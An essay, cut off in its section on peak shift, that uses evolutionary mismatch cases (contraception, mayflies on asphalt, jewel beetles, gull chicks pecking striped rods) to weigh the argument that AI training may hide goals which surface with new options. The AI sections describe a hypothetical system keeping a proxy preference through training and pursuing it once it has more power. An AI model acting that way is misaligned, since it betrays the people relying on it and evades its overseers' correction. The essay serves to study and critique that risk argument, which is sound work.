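# Evolutionary mismatch as evidence that new options expose hidden goals

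## The argument from new options and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that raised an organism's fitness in the environment where it evolved lowers fitness in a changed one. For example, insects lay eggs on asphalt that looks like water, and people surrounded by cheap sweets eat more sugar than is good for them. Biologists and psychologists study such cases to learn about animals and people. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also use them to argue that an AI system trained under a restricted set of options may have goals that nobody has seen, which will show only once the system can do more.

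Contraception is the usual example. For most of human history sex led to children often enough that a desire for sex could serve reproduction without anyone giving reproduction a thought. Reliable contraceptives broke the connection, and people who had them went on having sex while having fewer children, although learning and culture also bear on family size. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

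1. Natural selection rewarded reproduction.
2. People acquired drives, such as sexual desire, that went together with reproduction under the options their ancestors had.
3. A new option, contraception, separated the drives from reproduction.
4. People followed the drives.
5. So their behaviour under the old options had not revealed what they wanted.
6. Training also rewards an AI system for its behaviour under a limited set of options, so the same may hold for the system: good behaviour in training may not reveal what it will pursue when it gets new options.

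Steps 1 to 4 are claims about human history, and evidence could overturn any of them. Step 5 is an inference, and step 6 is an analogy. Most of the disagreement is over how likely the possibility in step 6 is.

### How selection leaves an animal with drives

Natural selection is an optimizer only in a limited sense. Organisms differ in heritable ways, some designs leave more copies than others because of those differences, and over many generations these designs replace the others. The anthropologist Donald Symons stresses that the differences must cause the reproductive success. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he uses "fitness" to mean the average number of offspring that a design leaves, rather than the number one individual happens to have, so a single childless couple proves nothing about a design's fitness. Selection also has no foresight. The anthropologist John Tooby and the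 psychologist Leda Cosmides therefore argue in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that present conditions cannot explain an organism's present design, because selection built that design earlier.

The selection objective of an optimizing process is what the process rewards. For natural selection, this is wider than a count of offspring, because relatives share many genes and a gene can spread by making its bearer help them. Biologists call the wider measure inclusive fitness, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. A daughter shares a given variant of her mother's genes with a chance of one half, and a full sister's daughter with a chance of one quarter, so two extra nieces through a full sister count as much as one extra daughter. In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker describes two traits that puzzled biologists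 through the 1950s and that inclusive fitness explains. A bee's barbed stinger tears the bee apart, but the queen whom the worker defends carries copies of the genes for it. Milk drains nutrients from a mother, but the young who drink it are likely to carry the genes for making milk. So a small family is not by itself proof of lost inclusive fitness. Pinker finds strained the suggestion that celibate people make up their loss by raising nieces and nephews, but ruling it out requires counting how many extra nieces and nephews result from their help.

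There are two ways to explain why people eat sweet fruit. The ultimate cause is the history of selection: ancestors who liked sugar left more descendants. The proximate cause is the machinery at work in the eater now, a sensor on the tongue connected to circuits that make the eater want more. Only the machinery is present in the organism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, illustrates this with a screwdriver. A designer's intention brought the tool into existence, but the intention is not in the metal, and a Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) applies the same distinction to the taste bud, which exists because a long run of ancestors ate apples and reproduced. Today it may lead people to eat chocolate, gain weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children, the reverse of what its history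 would suggest.

Tooby and Cosmides think people confuse the two kinds of cause because feedback in evolution looks a little like the pursuit of a goal, and observers mistake that "goal" for the organism's own. They write that some psychological mechanisms do regulate behaviour to bring about a state of the world that the mind represents. But nobody can work out which states a mind represents just by identifying what selection rewarded.

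Selection also has to work through what an animal can perceive. Symons hypothesizes that men are most attracted, other things equal, to women who have recently become fertile and have not yet had a child. Selection could at most have given men responses to features that went along with age over many generations, perhaps skin texture or facial proportions, rather than a detector of age itself. Such a feature is a cue, meaning something perceptible that an organism responds to because it used to accompany something useful. Symons adds that women in societies with contraception typically keep a youthful appearance far longer than women did in ancestral conditions. If he is right, contraception has changed what the cue accompanies as well as what people can do.

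Some drives are goals in the full sense, meaning that the person represents an outcome and changes course when the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing it. A proxy goal is one that correlated with the selection objective during shaping but differs from it. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why selection would produce proxies. Sugary food in autumn becomes fat, which carries the animal through winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. An ordinary animal cannot follow that chain, but it can learn where the apples are if they taste good. On this account, a reward such as taste is close to behaviour and far from reproduction, but selection favoured it because it correlated with reproduction.

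Whether a proxy diverges from the selection objective depends on the option set, the actions or objects available to an agent at a given time. Symons gives an example from outside modern cities. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, had only recently got tobacco and cannabis when an anthropologist named Bailey described them in 1985. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Bailey knew of Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and among Efe men wealth was correlated with getting wives. An observer who saw only the old option set could not have known that some Efe would spend an eleven-hour day this way.

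### What the old choices leave open

Suppose an observer has a perfect record of what people chose before contraception and tries to infer their goal from it. Two candidates are sex and children.

| Option | When available | Value if the goal is sex | Value if the goal is children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex without contraception | Always | High | High |
| No sex | Always | Low | Low |
| Sex with contraception | Recently | High | Low |

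Both goals rank the two old options the same way, so either would have produced the same record, and more observations of the same kind, however careful, would not help. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that more than one hypothesis fits all the data a given setting can produce. The problem is quite general. Three options can be ranked in six strict orders. Seeing someone prefer one old option to the other rules out three of them, and the remaining three put the new option first, second and last. The old choices therefore can't show where the new option ranks. Only another kind of knowledge could, such as knowledge of the mechanism that produces the choices.

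Contraceptive use gives only limited evidence about people's goals, though. A person whose only goal was sex would have no reason to prefer sex with contraception to sex without it, because the table gives both the same value. People who go to some trouble over contraception must care about something else too, presumably about not having a child, or not having one yet. Regular use is good evidence that people don't aim to have as many children as possible, but it isn't evidence that they want none, since a couple who hope for two and want to bring them up well also have good reason to use it.

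The table also depends on the assumption that there is a goal to find. A cue-bound mechanism, which produces a response to a cue whatever the result, could generate the same pattern of choices in an animal that represents no outcome. This explanation is easy to believe for an insect on asphalt but hard to believe for human contraception, since taking a pill every day to prevent something months away looks like planning.

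### From a quarrel over method to a warning about AI

The biological part of the argument comes from a dispute among researchers who studied human behaviour in evolutionary terms. According to Pinker, the slogan of sociobiology in the 1970s was that the brain maximizes fitness and people strive to spread their genes. Contraception, adoption and vows of celibacy were obvious problems for this view. Some researchers looked for hidden reproductive benefits in such behaviour, while others decided that human behaviour had nothing to do with biology.

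Symons, Tooby and Cosmides rejected both responses. They argued that the theory of natural selection implies that organisms have adaptations, mechanisms that used to promote fitness, and run them in whatever surroundings they find themselves. It does not imply that organisms maximize fitness. Symons therefore objected to explaining a trait by correlating it with the number of children people now have. Fever, for example, may help a mammal fight infection, yet the animals with the highest fevers may leave the fewest young because they were the sickest to begin with. He considered the human taste for sugar an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today. Tooby and Cosmides argued that when a behaviour still promotes fitness by more than coincidence, it does so because the present resembles the past in the respects that matter to the mechanism.

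This programme used new options to study mechanisms, without suggesting, as the AI argument does, that the results would come as a shock. Symons called novel environments a series of natural experiments on adaptations. He thought fast food might reveal more about the mechanisms of human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, and he wanted to isolate the active substances in tobacco and cannabis to see what they do to the brain.

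Yudkowsky adopted the thesis in his two 2007 essays and credited it to Tooby and Cosmides. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds an explanation of why selection did not simply produce creatures that want inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that eating leads to descendants, and it would give up sweets if it learned that eating them no longer did. But the knowledge it would need is very recent, and brains that learn from rewards evolved millions of years before brains that reason about distant consequences. When reasoning appeared, using it to pursue the existing rewards took a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one abstract aim. This explanation is the argument's best support for step 2. The essay also complicates step 6, because Yudkowsky remarks that a human engineer would have seen the problem and built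 the system differently.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the comparison with AI explicit. He describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system starts to work well in domains far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not carry over to them. Apes ate from hunger and had sex because it felt good. Their human descendants became able to understand inclusive fitness, but they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms. According to Soares, competence carries over because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls a system's objectives towards the ones its makers intended.

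Soares does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, though he says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. He admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. His position relies on the strongest form of step 5, that behaviour under the old options reveals nothing about goals. If that is right, good behaviour under those options cannot reassure anyone, and bad behaviour should not cause much alarm either.

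The argument reached a general audience in September 2025 with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose leading example is food. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book describes how selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and how a liking for the taste of sugar led them to it. Their descendants then made sucralose, which supplies the taste without the energy. An AI system that learns from people's approval might similarly acquire an inner preference. Once it has more power, it might best satisfy that preference with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

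The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the reasoning is too broad, since it would also apply to any descendants of ours whom selection or training had changed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the comparison between evolution and AI training. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he points out that people had no concept of inclusive fitness while selection was shaping them, whereas AI systems learn concepts such as honesty early in training.

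### Different, hidden, unpredictable

Writers who use the contraception example tend to draw three conclusions from it in one breath, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The claim that people's goals differ from the selection objective is about as secure as any in this area, and it does not depend on contraception. Yudkowsky notes that no one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and people could not have had a goal they could not represent. They could represent children and want them, but that desire is a proxy, since adopting an unrelated child can satisfy it without passing on the parents' genes.

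The goals were hidden from an observer who had only the record of old choices to go on. They can hardly have been hidden from the people themselves, who knew they enjoyed sex before they had condoms and could have said so if asked. Pinker warns against thinking of the aims of the genes as people's "deepest, truest, most hidden motives". In the human case, nobody saw the selection objective, but what people wanted was easy to see. The human example cannot settle whether an AI system's goals are equally open to inspection, or whether its reports about them are equally reliable.

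The most ambitious conclusion is that the goals were unpredictable, and the book relies on it. In passages that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's essay in January 2026, disagreed about the human cases. He argued that any creature with limited resources will detect its successes by roughly checking a few features, so one should expect it to respond to new things that share those features, as ice cream and sucralose do. Erich Grunewald answered that this might work for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. They may both be right, since one can foresee that a taste for sweetness will persist after it stops being useful without foreseeing which sweet things people will invent.

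So a goal can be hidden in the old choices and still be predictable from the mechanism. A goal that is already obvious can also lead to later behaviour that surprises everybody. Warning engineers not to trust good behaviour in training requires only the claim that such behaviour can hide a goal. Anyone who argues that no method of foresight will work has to defend the claim of unpredictability, and the example of contraception is not enough to support it.

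### What a judge of the argument has to settle

The order of the following questions matters, because a "no" early on can make the later ones idle for the case in hand.

1. Is the case a real mismatch? The behaviour must have raised fitness under the old conditions and must lower it now, by a count that includes relatives and later generations.
2. What does the agent prefer when it can choose freely between the old options and the new one? An animal that takes a bad option may simply have had no better one.
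3. Does a goal produce the behaviour, or a fixed response to a cue? Only a goal can be a hidden goal.
4. Could someone who knew the mechanism, but had not yet seen the new option, have predicted the response?
5. How much of the response comes from inherited drives, and how much from learning and culture? Step 2 of the argument credits selection with the drives, and if people learned them the story changes.
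6. Once the mismatch has appeared, can anything correct it, and how quickly?
7. Does the training of an AI system resemble natural selection in the respects that produced the mismatch? A good answer has to name those respects, which means having answered the other six.

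## How to tell that a behaviour is a real mismatch

Biologists who study wild animals usually call a mismatch in behaviour a trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) explains that animals choose by cues that used to go with good outcomes. A trap forms when people suddenly change the environment and the same cues lead the animals to choices that reduce their survival or reproduction. If the choice is about where to live, it is an ecological trap. An evolutionary trap can involve any decision, including what to eat or when to breed.

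A claimed case has to pass three tests:

1. **Novelty.** The option, or the change that made it harmful, was absent while selection shaped the behaviour.
2. **Preference.** When the animal can choose freely, it prefers the harmful option or at least fails to avoid it.
3. **Fitness.** Animals that take the option survive or reproduce less well than they would with an alternative that is open to them.

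The tests of preference and fitness come from Robertson and Hutto's (2006) *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*. They think recent change is the most likely cause of a trap, but not a necessary one. A trap that covers only a tiny part of a species' range exerts little selection on the whole population, so it could last a very long time. But the argument from new options needs novelty, because a harm that animals have always lived with is not evidence of what happens when their options change.

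Robertson and Hutto also distinguish three ways in which a habitat can become a trap. It can become more attractive without getting better, get worse without becoming less attractive, or become more attractive while getting worse. They imagine an insect-eating bird that settles where the leaves look fresh and green. If foresters spray part of the wood with insecticide, the leaves look the same but the food is gone. As far as the bird can tell, it has the same options as before, but one of them now has a different result. Contraception, by contrast, gave people a new option. Cases like the sprayed wood are real mismatches, but they bear less directly on an argument about new options.

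### Trapped, indifferent or crowded out

An animal may live in a bad habitat because it prefers it to a better one, which Robertson and Hutto call a severe trap, or because it is indifferent between the two, which they call an equal-preference trap. If it is there only because the better habitat was full, it is not in a trap.

Suppose 100 female birds can nest in a meadow, where a female raises three young on average, or in a new hayfield, where mowing leaves her with one. The meadow has room for every female in the two trap cases below, but for only 40 in the last case.

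| Situation | Females in meadow | Females in hayfield | Average young per female | Average if the hayfield closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe trap: most prefer the hayfield | 20 | 80 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Equal-preference trap: they settle at random | 50 | 50 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lack of better options: all prefer the meadow | 40 | 60 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

More females nest in the hayfield when the meadow is full than when they are indifferent, and on average they raise fewer young. An observer who only counted birds and chicks could easily mistake these crowded-out females for trapped ones. But a trapped female raises two fewer young by nesting in the hayfield, while a crowded-out female would raise none without it. Closing the hayfield would therefore help in the first two cases but do harm when the meadow is full.

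To tell the cases apart, an observer could free up space in the meadow. Crowded-out birds would move into it, while birds in a severe trap would mostly stay put. Population biologists call a habitat a "sink" if births there do not make up for deaths, whether or not animals like it. *When good animals love bad habitats* warns that population models commonly assume sinks and leave out habitat choice, which can hide a trap and make a population's prospects look too good.

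Robertson and Hutto define preference as the likelihood that an animal chooses a resource when others are available. The density of animals in a habitat is a poor guide to preference, because dominant animals may have forced others to settle there. Robertson and Hutto suggest watching which sites migrants occupy first, where dominant animals hold territory, and whether residents return to the same site. Numbers in a favoured habitat should also stay steady from year to year, since animals spill over into less favoured ones mainly when the population is high. Each of these signs can be misleading. Early arrivals, for example, may differ from late ones in age as well as preference. Robertson and Hutto therefore recommend choice experiments where feasible, though a laboratory may lack the competitors and some of the cues found in the wild.

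### Mayflies on asphalt

An asphalt road near Budapest runs within a few metres of a mountain creek where mayflies emerge. On evenings in May and June, the mayflies swarm and mate above the road, and many females lay their eggs on it. Each female's egg packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die on the asphalt.

In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) proposed that polarized light attracts mayflies to the roads. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and in unpolarized light the vibrations have no favoured direction. A smooth, level surface such as calm water reflects mainly the horizontal vibrations, and many water insects find water by this horizontally polarized light. Entomologists had supposed that mayflies use roads as landmarks for gathering, or that wet roads shine like water. Kriska and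 his colleagues objected that mayflies don't normally lay eggs on landmarks, and that they lay them on completely dry roads.

In 1996 and 1997, Kriska and colleagues laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on a road and shuffled their positions at random. They counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. In 14 counts of one species on the evening of 23 May 1996, they recorded a total of 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. They also measured how bright each surface was and how strongly it polarized light.

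| Surface | Degree of polarization | Relative brightness | What the mayflies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 23% | Landed in large numbers |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | 26% | Swarmed, mated and laid eggs |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | 18% | Landed in small numbers |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 24% | Mostly ignored it |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 98% | Mostly ignored it |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | 100% | Mostly ignored it |

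Darkness cannot explain the pattern, because the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic. Smell is an unlikely explanation, since both plastics were the same polyethylene. Temperature is also unlikely, since it did not differ between the sheets. When the experimenters carried the black sheet slowly and kept it level, the swarm followed. When they held it upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies ignored it. Mayflies that they netted over the black plastic and released on another material flew back to the plastic.

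Asphalt can attract mayflies more strongly than the creek does, for several reasons. Some light enters the water and comes back out vertically polarized, which weakens the horizontal polarization of the light reflected from the surface, whereas asphalt absorbs the light that enters it. Ripples also make the direction of polarization uneven across the creek, while it is uniform across the road. Mayflies mate only under open sky, which the road has, but trees cover much of the creek. The road is also warmer, which prolongs swarming by about 15 minutes. Kriska and colleagues call the light from the road a supernormal stimulus, meaning one that draws a stronger response than the natural object.

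Robertson and Hutto count mayflies laying eggs on asphalt roads as a severe trap and among the best-supported cases in the literature. The evidence has a gap, though, because all the test sheets lay on the road and nobody counted how many mayflies chose the road over the creek. Mayflies swarmed over both, and females laid eggs on both. It is reasonable to infer that they prefer the road, given their attraction to strongly polarized surfaces and the measurements of road and creek. If that inference were wrong, this would still be an equal-preference trap, because a female that lays on asphalt a few metres from open water has failed to avoid the asphalt. No egg laid on the road survives, so the fitness test hardly needs statistics.

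Strong horizontal polarization used to indicate water, but beside this creek it may indicate a road, so following the cue no longer reliably brings the benefit. We can't tell from the counts what a mayfly wants, or whether it wants anything. It might represent water, look for it and mistake the road for it. Or polarized light might trigger egg-laying without the mayfly aiming at any outcome. Kriska and colleagues noticed that their mayflies stayed on the asphalt after touching it, although some other water insects soon leave an unsuitable surface. They suggest that the strong visual signal suppressed the other senses. Staying on the asphalt is some evidence for a fixed response, but an insect that wanted water and could not feel the difference would behave the same way. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) point out in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* that biologists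 still understand little about the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps.

### Beer bottles and exotic snails

The evidence for the best-known trap is much thinner. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reports that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to copulate with discarded beer bottles. It suggests that the colour of the glass and the reflections from its small bumps triggered this behaviour, since a female's back has a similar sheen. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes Gwynne and Rentz's account of a small field test in which two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour and a total of six males mounted bottles. The males stayed until the experimenters removed them, and one held on while ants bit his genitals.

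Beer bottles are new to beetles, but Gwynne and Rentz did not have males choose between a bottle and a female, or measure how many offspring the males lost through the error. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled pieces of many beetles on the ground around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged the males off. Gwynne said that an occasional mating error does males little harm because sperm takes little to produce. The behaviour is a misfire, a single act that no longer brings the result for which selection favoured it. It probably also lowers the males' fitness, but the evidence for that is only anecdotal.

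The Everglade snail kite, an endangered bird of prey in Florida, looked like a stronger candidate. It used to live almost entirely on one native snail. In 2004, a larger exotic snail established itself in part of the kite's range. Kites have trouble handling the biggest of these snails, and biologists feared that young birds would get too little energy from them. Yet kites ate so many that they seemed to prefer the exotic snail, which made an evolutionary trap plausible.

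In *Experimental Test of Preferences for an Invasive Prey by an Endangered Predator*, Wilcox and Fletcher (2016) placed two trays of live snails just under the water, one to three metres from a perch where a kite habitually fed. In 25 trials with native snails in one tray and exotic snails in the other, the kites took a native snail first 13 times and an exotic one 12 times. In another 39 trials, with exotic snails of different sizes, the kites preferred medium ones, 50 to 65 millimetres long, about the size of a large native snail. Wilcox and Fletcher conclude that kites eat so many exotic snails because the snails are abundant, and that their experiments refute the idea of a trap.

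"Refute" is a little strong for the comparison of species. An equal-preference trap would also produce indifference if the exotic snail were the worse food. With only 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of choosing the exotic snail first runs from about 28% to 69%. The preference for medium snails is better evidence, because the feared harm came from large ones. The harm itself is also in doubt. Cattau and colleagues, whose 2016 population study Wilcox and Fletcher cite, reported that the exotic snail had both good and bad effects on kites, and that the net result was population growth. Native snails are also thought to have declined, so a kite that eats exotic ones may be taking the best food it can find.

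### How claims go wrong

There are other cases like the kites. Robertson and Hutto examined 45 peer-reviewed papers that claimed evidence of an ecological trap or had been cited as providing it. Only eight (18%) measured preference reasonably well, and only five (11%) met all of Robertson and Hutto's criteria. They rated the evidence as strong in three of the five: the studies of the mayflies, of dragonflies that land on oil slicks even with suitable water nearby, and of indigo buntings at artificial forest edges. In the bunting study, Weldon and Haddad compared patches of cleared forest with more and less edge. Older males held territories in the patches with more edge and returned to them more faithfully, although nests there did worse, presumably because edges also attract predators. Robertson and Hutto rated the other two studies, on longspurs and blackcaps, as weak because they lacked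 replicated plots.

The 11% shows how readily people accepted a case as a trap without the evidence for it. It does not measure how common traps are in nature, and Robertson and Blumstein (2019) have since reported them in a wide range of animals, including important pollinators and many threatened species. Many of the 45 papers had other aims, so failing the criteria does not make them bad studies.

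The most common mistake was not giving the animals a choice. Eighteen papers used the density of animals or nests as a measure of preference, and six more inferred preference from uneven use of a habitat. Five relied on artificial nests, which can show where predators attack but not where birds would choose to build.

Other papers left out fitness. Six estimated neither survival nor reproduction, and only one estimated both. An experiment with Australian midges shows why this omission matters. In *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019) let females lay eggs in water from four wetlands around Melbourne. The females preferred water from the wetlands with more metal pollution, but the eggs and larvae survived just as well there, so the preference did not appear to be a trap. In a separate test with salt, females laid fewer eggs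 in saltier water but did not avoid it completely, and fewer of the offspring there hatched, survived and emerged as adults. At intermediate salt levels the eggs hatched and the damage appeared only in later stages, so a researcher who stopped at hatching would have missed it.

Researchers can also easily mistake an old harm for a new one. For example, dark surfaces lured water insects to their deaths before there were roads. Kriska and colleagues mention the natural asphalt seeps at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, which trapped such insects in the Pleistocene. A bird's choice of nest site may do badly this year and still be the best policy over many years, in which case bad years are among the conditions selection shaped the bird to cope with. Novelty is sometimes a matter of degree. Fresh water has always contained some salt, and midges may have evolved some resistance to it, but human activity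 is adding more.

The fitness test is difficult to apply to people because researchers dispute how to define fitness in a species with so much culture. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of evolutionary traps to human societies by considering effects on well-being as well as biological fitness. It also includes cases whose harm is only a hypothesis about the future. The paper defends this approach as a pragmatic choice given the disputes over fitness, and it may be a good one for studying threats to society. But it would confuse the argument from new options, which is about what natural selection rewarded and therefore needs fitness as its measure. Contraception, for example, can lower people's fitness and make their lives better, so it could be a mismatch in terms of fitness but a success in terms of well-being. Counting children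 is not enough to measure fitness, because parents of two might conceivably leave more grandchildren than parents of six.

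## Testing animals with artificial stimuli beyond the natural range

The mayflies beside the creek chose between surfaces that were already there, but biologists can learn more about a preference by making objects that an animal would never meet in nature. They build a dummy of some natural object, change one feature at a time and record how the animal responds. If they keep going until the dummy is bigger, redder or faster than any natural version, they may find that the animal responds most strongly to something outside the range its ancestors knew.

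The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made the method famous. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argues that innate behaviour responds to only a few features of a situation, even if the animal can perceive the rest. A male three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose belly turns red in spring, attacks other males that enter his territory. When Tinbergen placed models in more than 20 territories, the males attacked crude models with red undersides much more than lifelike ones without red. They also responded to posture. The same model could make a male fight when held head down, like a threatening rival, or lead the way to his nest when it was held head up, like a female ready to spawn. Tinbergen also cites Lack's work on robins, which attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

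Experiments like these pick out the features that matter. Mapping a preference takes a longer procedure:

1. Choose one feature, such as the width of a bill, and keep the others the same.
2. Make a series of dummies that starts below the natural range and continues well past it.
3. Present them in random order, or side by side, to animals with little experience of the real object, and count the responses.
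4. Plot the responses against the feature, then repeat with other features and with combinations.

An experimenter has found a supernormal stimulus if the response curve peaks beyond the natural value rather than at it. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, lists examples from many groups of animals. Magnus found in 1958 that male silver-washed fritillary butterflies respond more strongly when a female's wing pattern flashes faster than normal. Female widowbirds prefer males with artificially lengthened tails. Herring gulls and greylag geese respond more strongly to eggs of particular sizes and colours than to normal eggs.

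### Tinbergen's red spot

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1937 Goethe offered chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its spot painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red spot and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen thought Goethe had proved that the spot matters, but suggested also testing other colours and a patch at the base of the bill.

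Tinbergen's experiment used cardboard heads with patches of various colours in various positions. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though people often cite the experiment as proof that they prefer red. Tinbergen had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, which he later decided was an error of method, and he adjusted his figures. According to the abstract of an essay by the biologist Carel ten Cate, which his former student Machteld (2013) reproduces, Tinbergen's later publications departed increasingly from the original data on when and how he did the experiment and what he found. In the essay, ten Cate discusses whether Tinbergen's expectations biased him.

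In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran the experiment both ways with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had really done, red was not the favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, as he later claimed to have done, red came first and the order of the others did not change. The chicks had lost interest disproportionately in the model they saw most. Tinbergen had therefore guessed correctly what went wrong, but his adjusted figures were still not data. The presentation schedule alone could change which colour ranked first, so inferring a preference from such a test can be misleading.

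### A striped rod that beats a gull's head

In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, though it looks very little like a gull. They did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith did, using a related species, the lesser black-backed gull, on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that they had never seen a parent, and showed them the models in random order. In 30 seconds they pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked a card model of an adult's head. The rod's advantage is real, though smaller than the experiment's fame might suggest.

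The chicks' preference for thin rods also had a limit. Ross-Smith tested 54 chicks from the colony with rods of different diameters and counted 13.3 pecks at 1 mm, 18.6 at both 3 mm and 4.5 mm, 16.1 at 10 mm and 15.7 at 12 mm.

To find out which features gave the rod its effect, she ran two experiments with 22 incubator-hatched chicks each. In one she added a single feature of the rod to the model head, and in the other she added three of the rod's four features.

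| Feature | Pecks in 30 seconds with only this feature added | Pecks in 30 seconds with only this feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Plain model head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Complete rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The white stripes, which no gull has on its bill, mattered most in both experiments, and the red colour probably came second. An experimenter who varied only the features of the natural bill, such as its length or the size of its spot, would not have discovered the effect of the stripes. Tests with dummies can reveal preferences only for features the experimenter thinks to vary.

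In the first experiment the effects roughly added up. The four features separately raised the count by 6.7, 3.5, 0.6 and 0.1 pecks, a total of 10.9, and the complete rod raised it by 10.5. If this held generally, an experimenter could measure features one by one and predict the response to combinations that nobody had built. But the effects did not add up in the second experiment. A long, thin, red bill without stripes should have scored about 24, or 4 more than the plain head, but it scored 6 fewer than the plain head. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks pecked near their maximum once a model had several of the rod's features. A maximum could explain why some models had similar scores, but not why one scored below the plain head.

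In other gulls too, the response to combined features is not always the sum of the responses to each one. For *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Jack Hailman tested chicks with models at a colony in North Carolina. The chicks pecked 1.1 times a minute at a head without a bill, 7.1 times at a bill without a head and 19.2 times at the two together, which is more than twice the sum of the separate rates.

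### Is the rod a strange bill or an ordinary worm?

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a newborn chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the red spot looks long. The rod would therefore exaggerate the chick's first view of its parent. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head. Chicks pecked it 16.2 times in 30 seconds, no more often than they pecked the ordinary profile, though they aimed at the spot more accurately. The hypothesis also does not explain the white stripes, or why chicks of gull species that have no red spot also respond supernormally.

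She found more support for the idea that the rod resembles food. Parents feed young chicks many soft-bodied animals, including reddish, segmented worms, and when she offered chicks different foods, they chose items that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. She also cites an experiment by Conover and Miller (1981) in which chicks peeped at model heads but were relatively quiet while pecking vigorously at rods, which may be because chicks call to parents but not to food. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* suggests that tern chicks are also specially adapted to respond to fish-like objects attached to the beak.

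If the food hypothesis is right, the rod is supernormal only compared with a bill. It may be ordinary compared with a worm, in which case the chicks would be responding to something within the range their ancestors experienced. A stimulus therefore can't be called supernormal without knowing which natural object the response evolved for. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is instead an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

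### Why exaggeration works

Selection can shape responses only to things that animals meet. Suppose that bills have a redness between 4 and 6 on some scale, that everything else in the nest has a redness below 2, and that nothing is redder than 6. One chick pecks harder the redder an object is, while another pecks hardest at 5 and loses interest above 6. Both can tell a bill from the rest of the nest, and both get fed. They would behave very differently towards an object with a redness of 9, but no such object exists, so the difference doesn't affect their survival. Selection therefore can't favour one preference over the other, for the same reason that an observer faces the identification problem. The biologists Arak and Enquist argued in 1993 that such preferences can stay hidden until the animal meets the right stimulus.

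Learning can produce a similar effect within one lifetime. Suppose an experimenter rewards a pigeon for pecking at one colour but not for pecking at a similar one. In later tests with other colours, the pigeon may peck most at a colour it has never seen, which lies beyond the rewarded colour on the spectrum, further from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift, and it goes back to an experiment the psychologist Hanson published in 1959.

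One explanation is that training leaves two tendencies, to peck and to hold back, and that each spreads to similar colours. The invented numbers below show how this works. Pecking at colour 4 earned food, and pecking at colour 6 did not.

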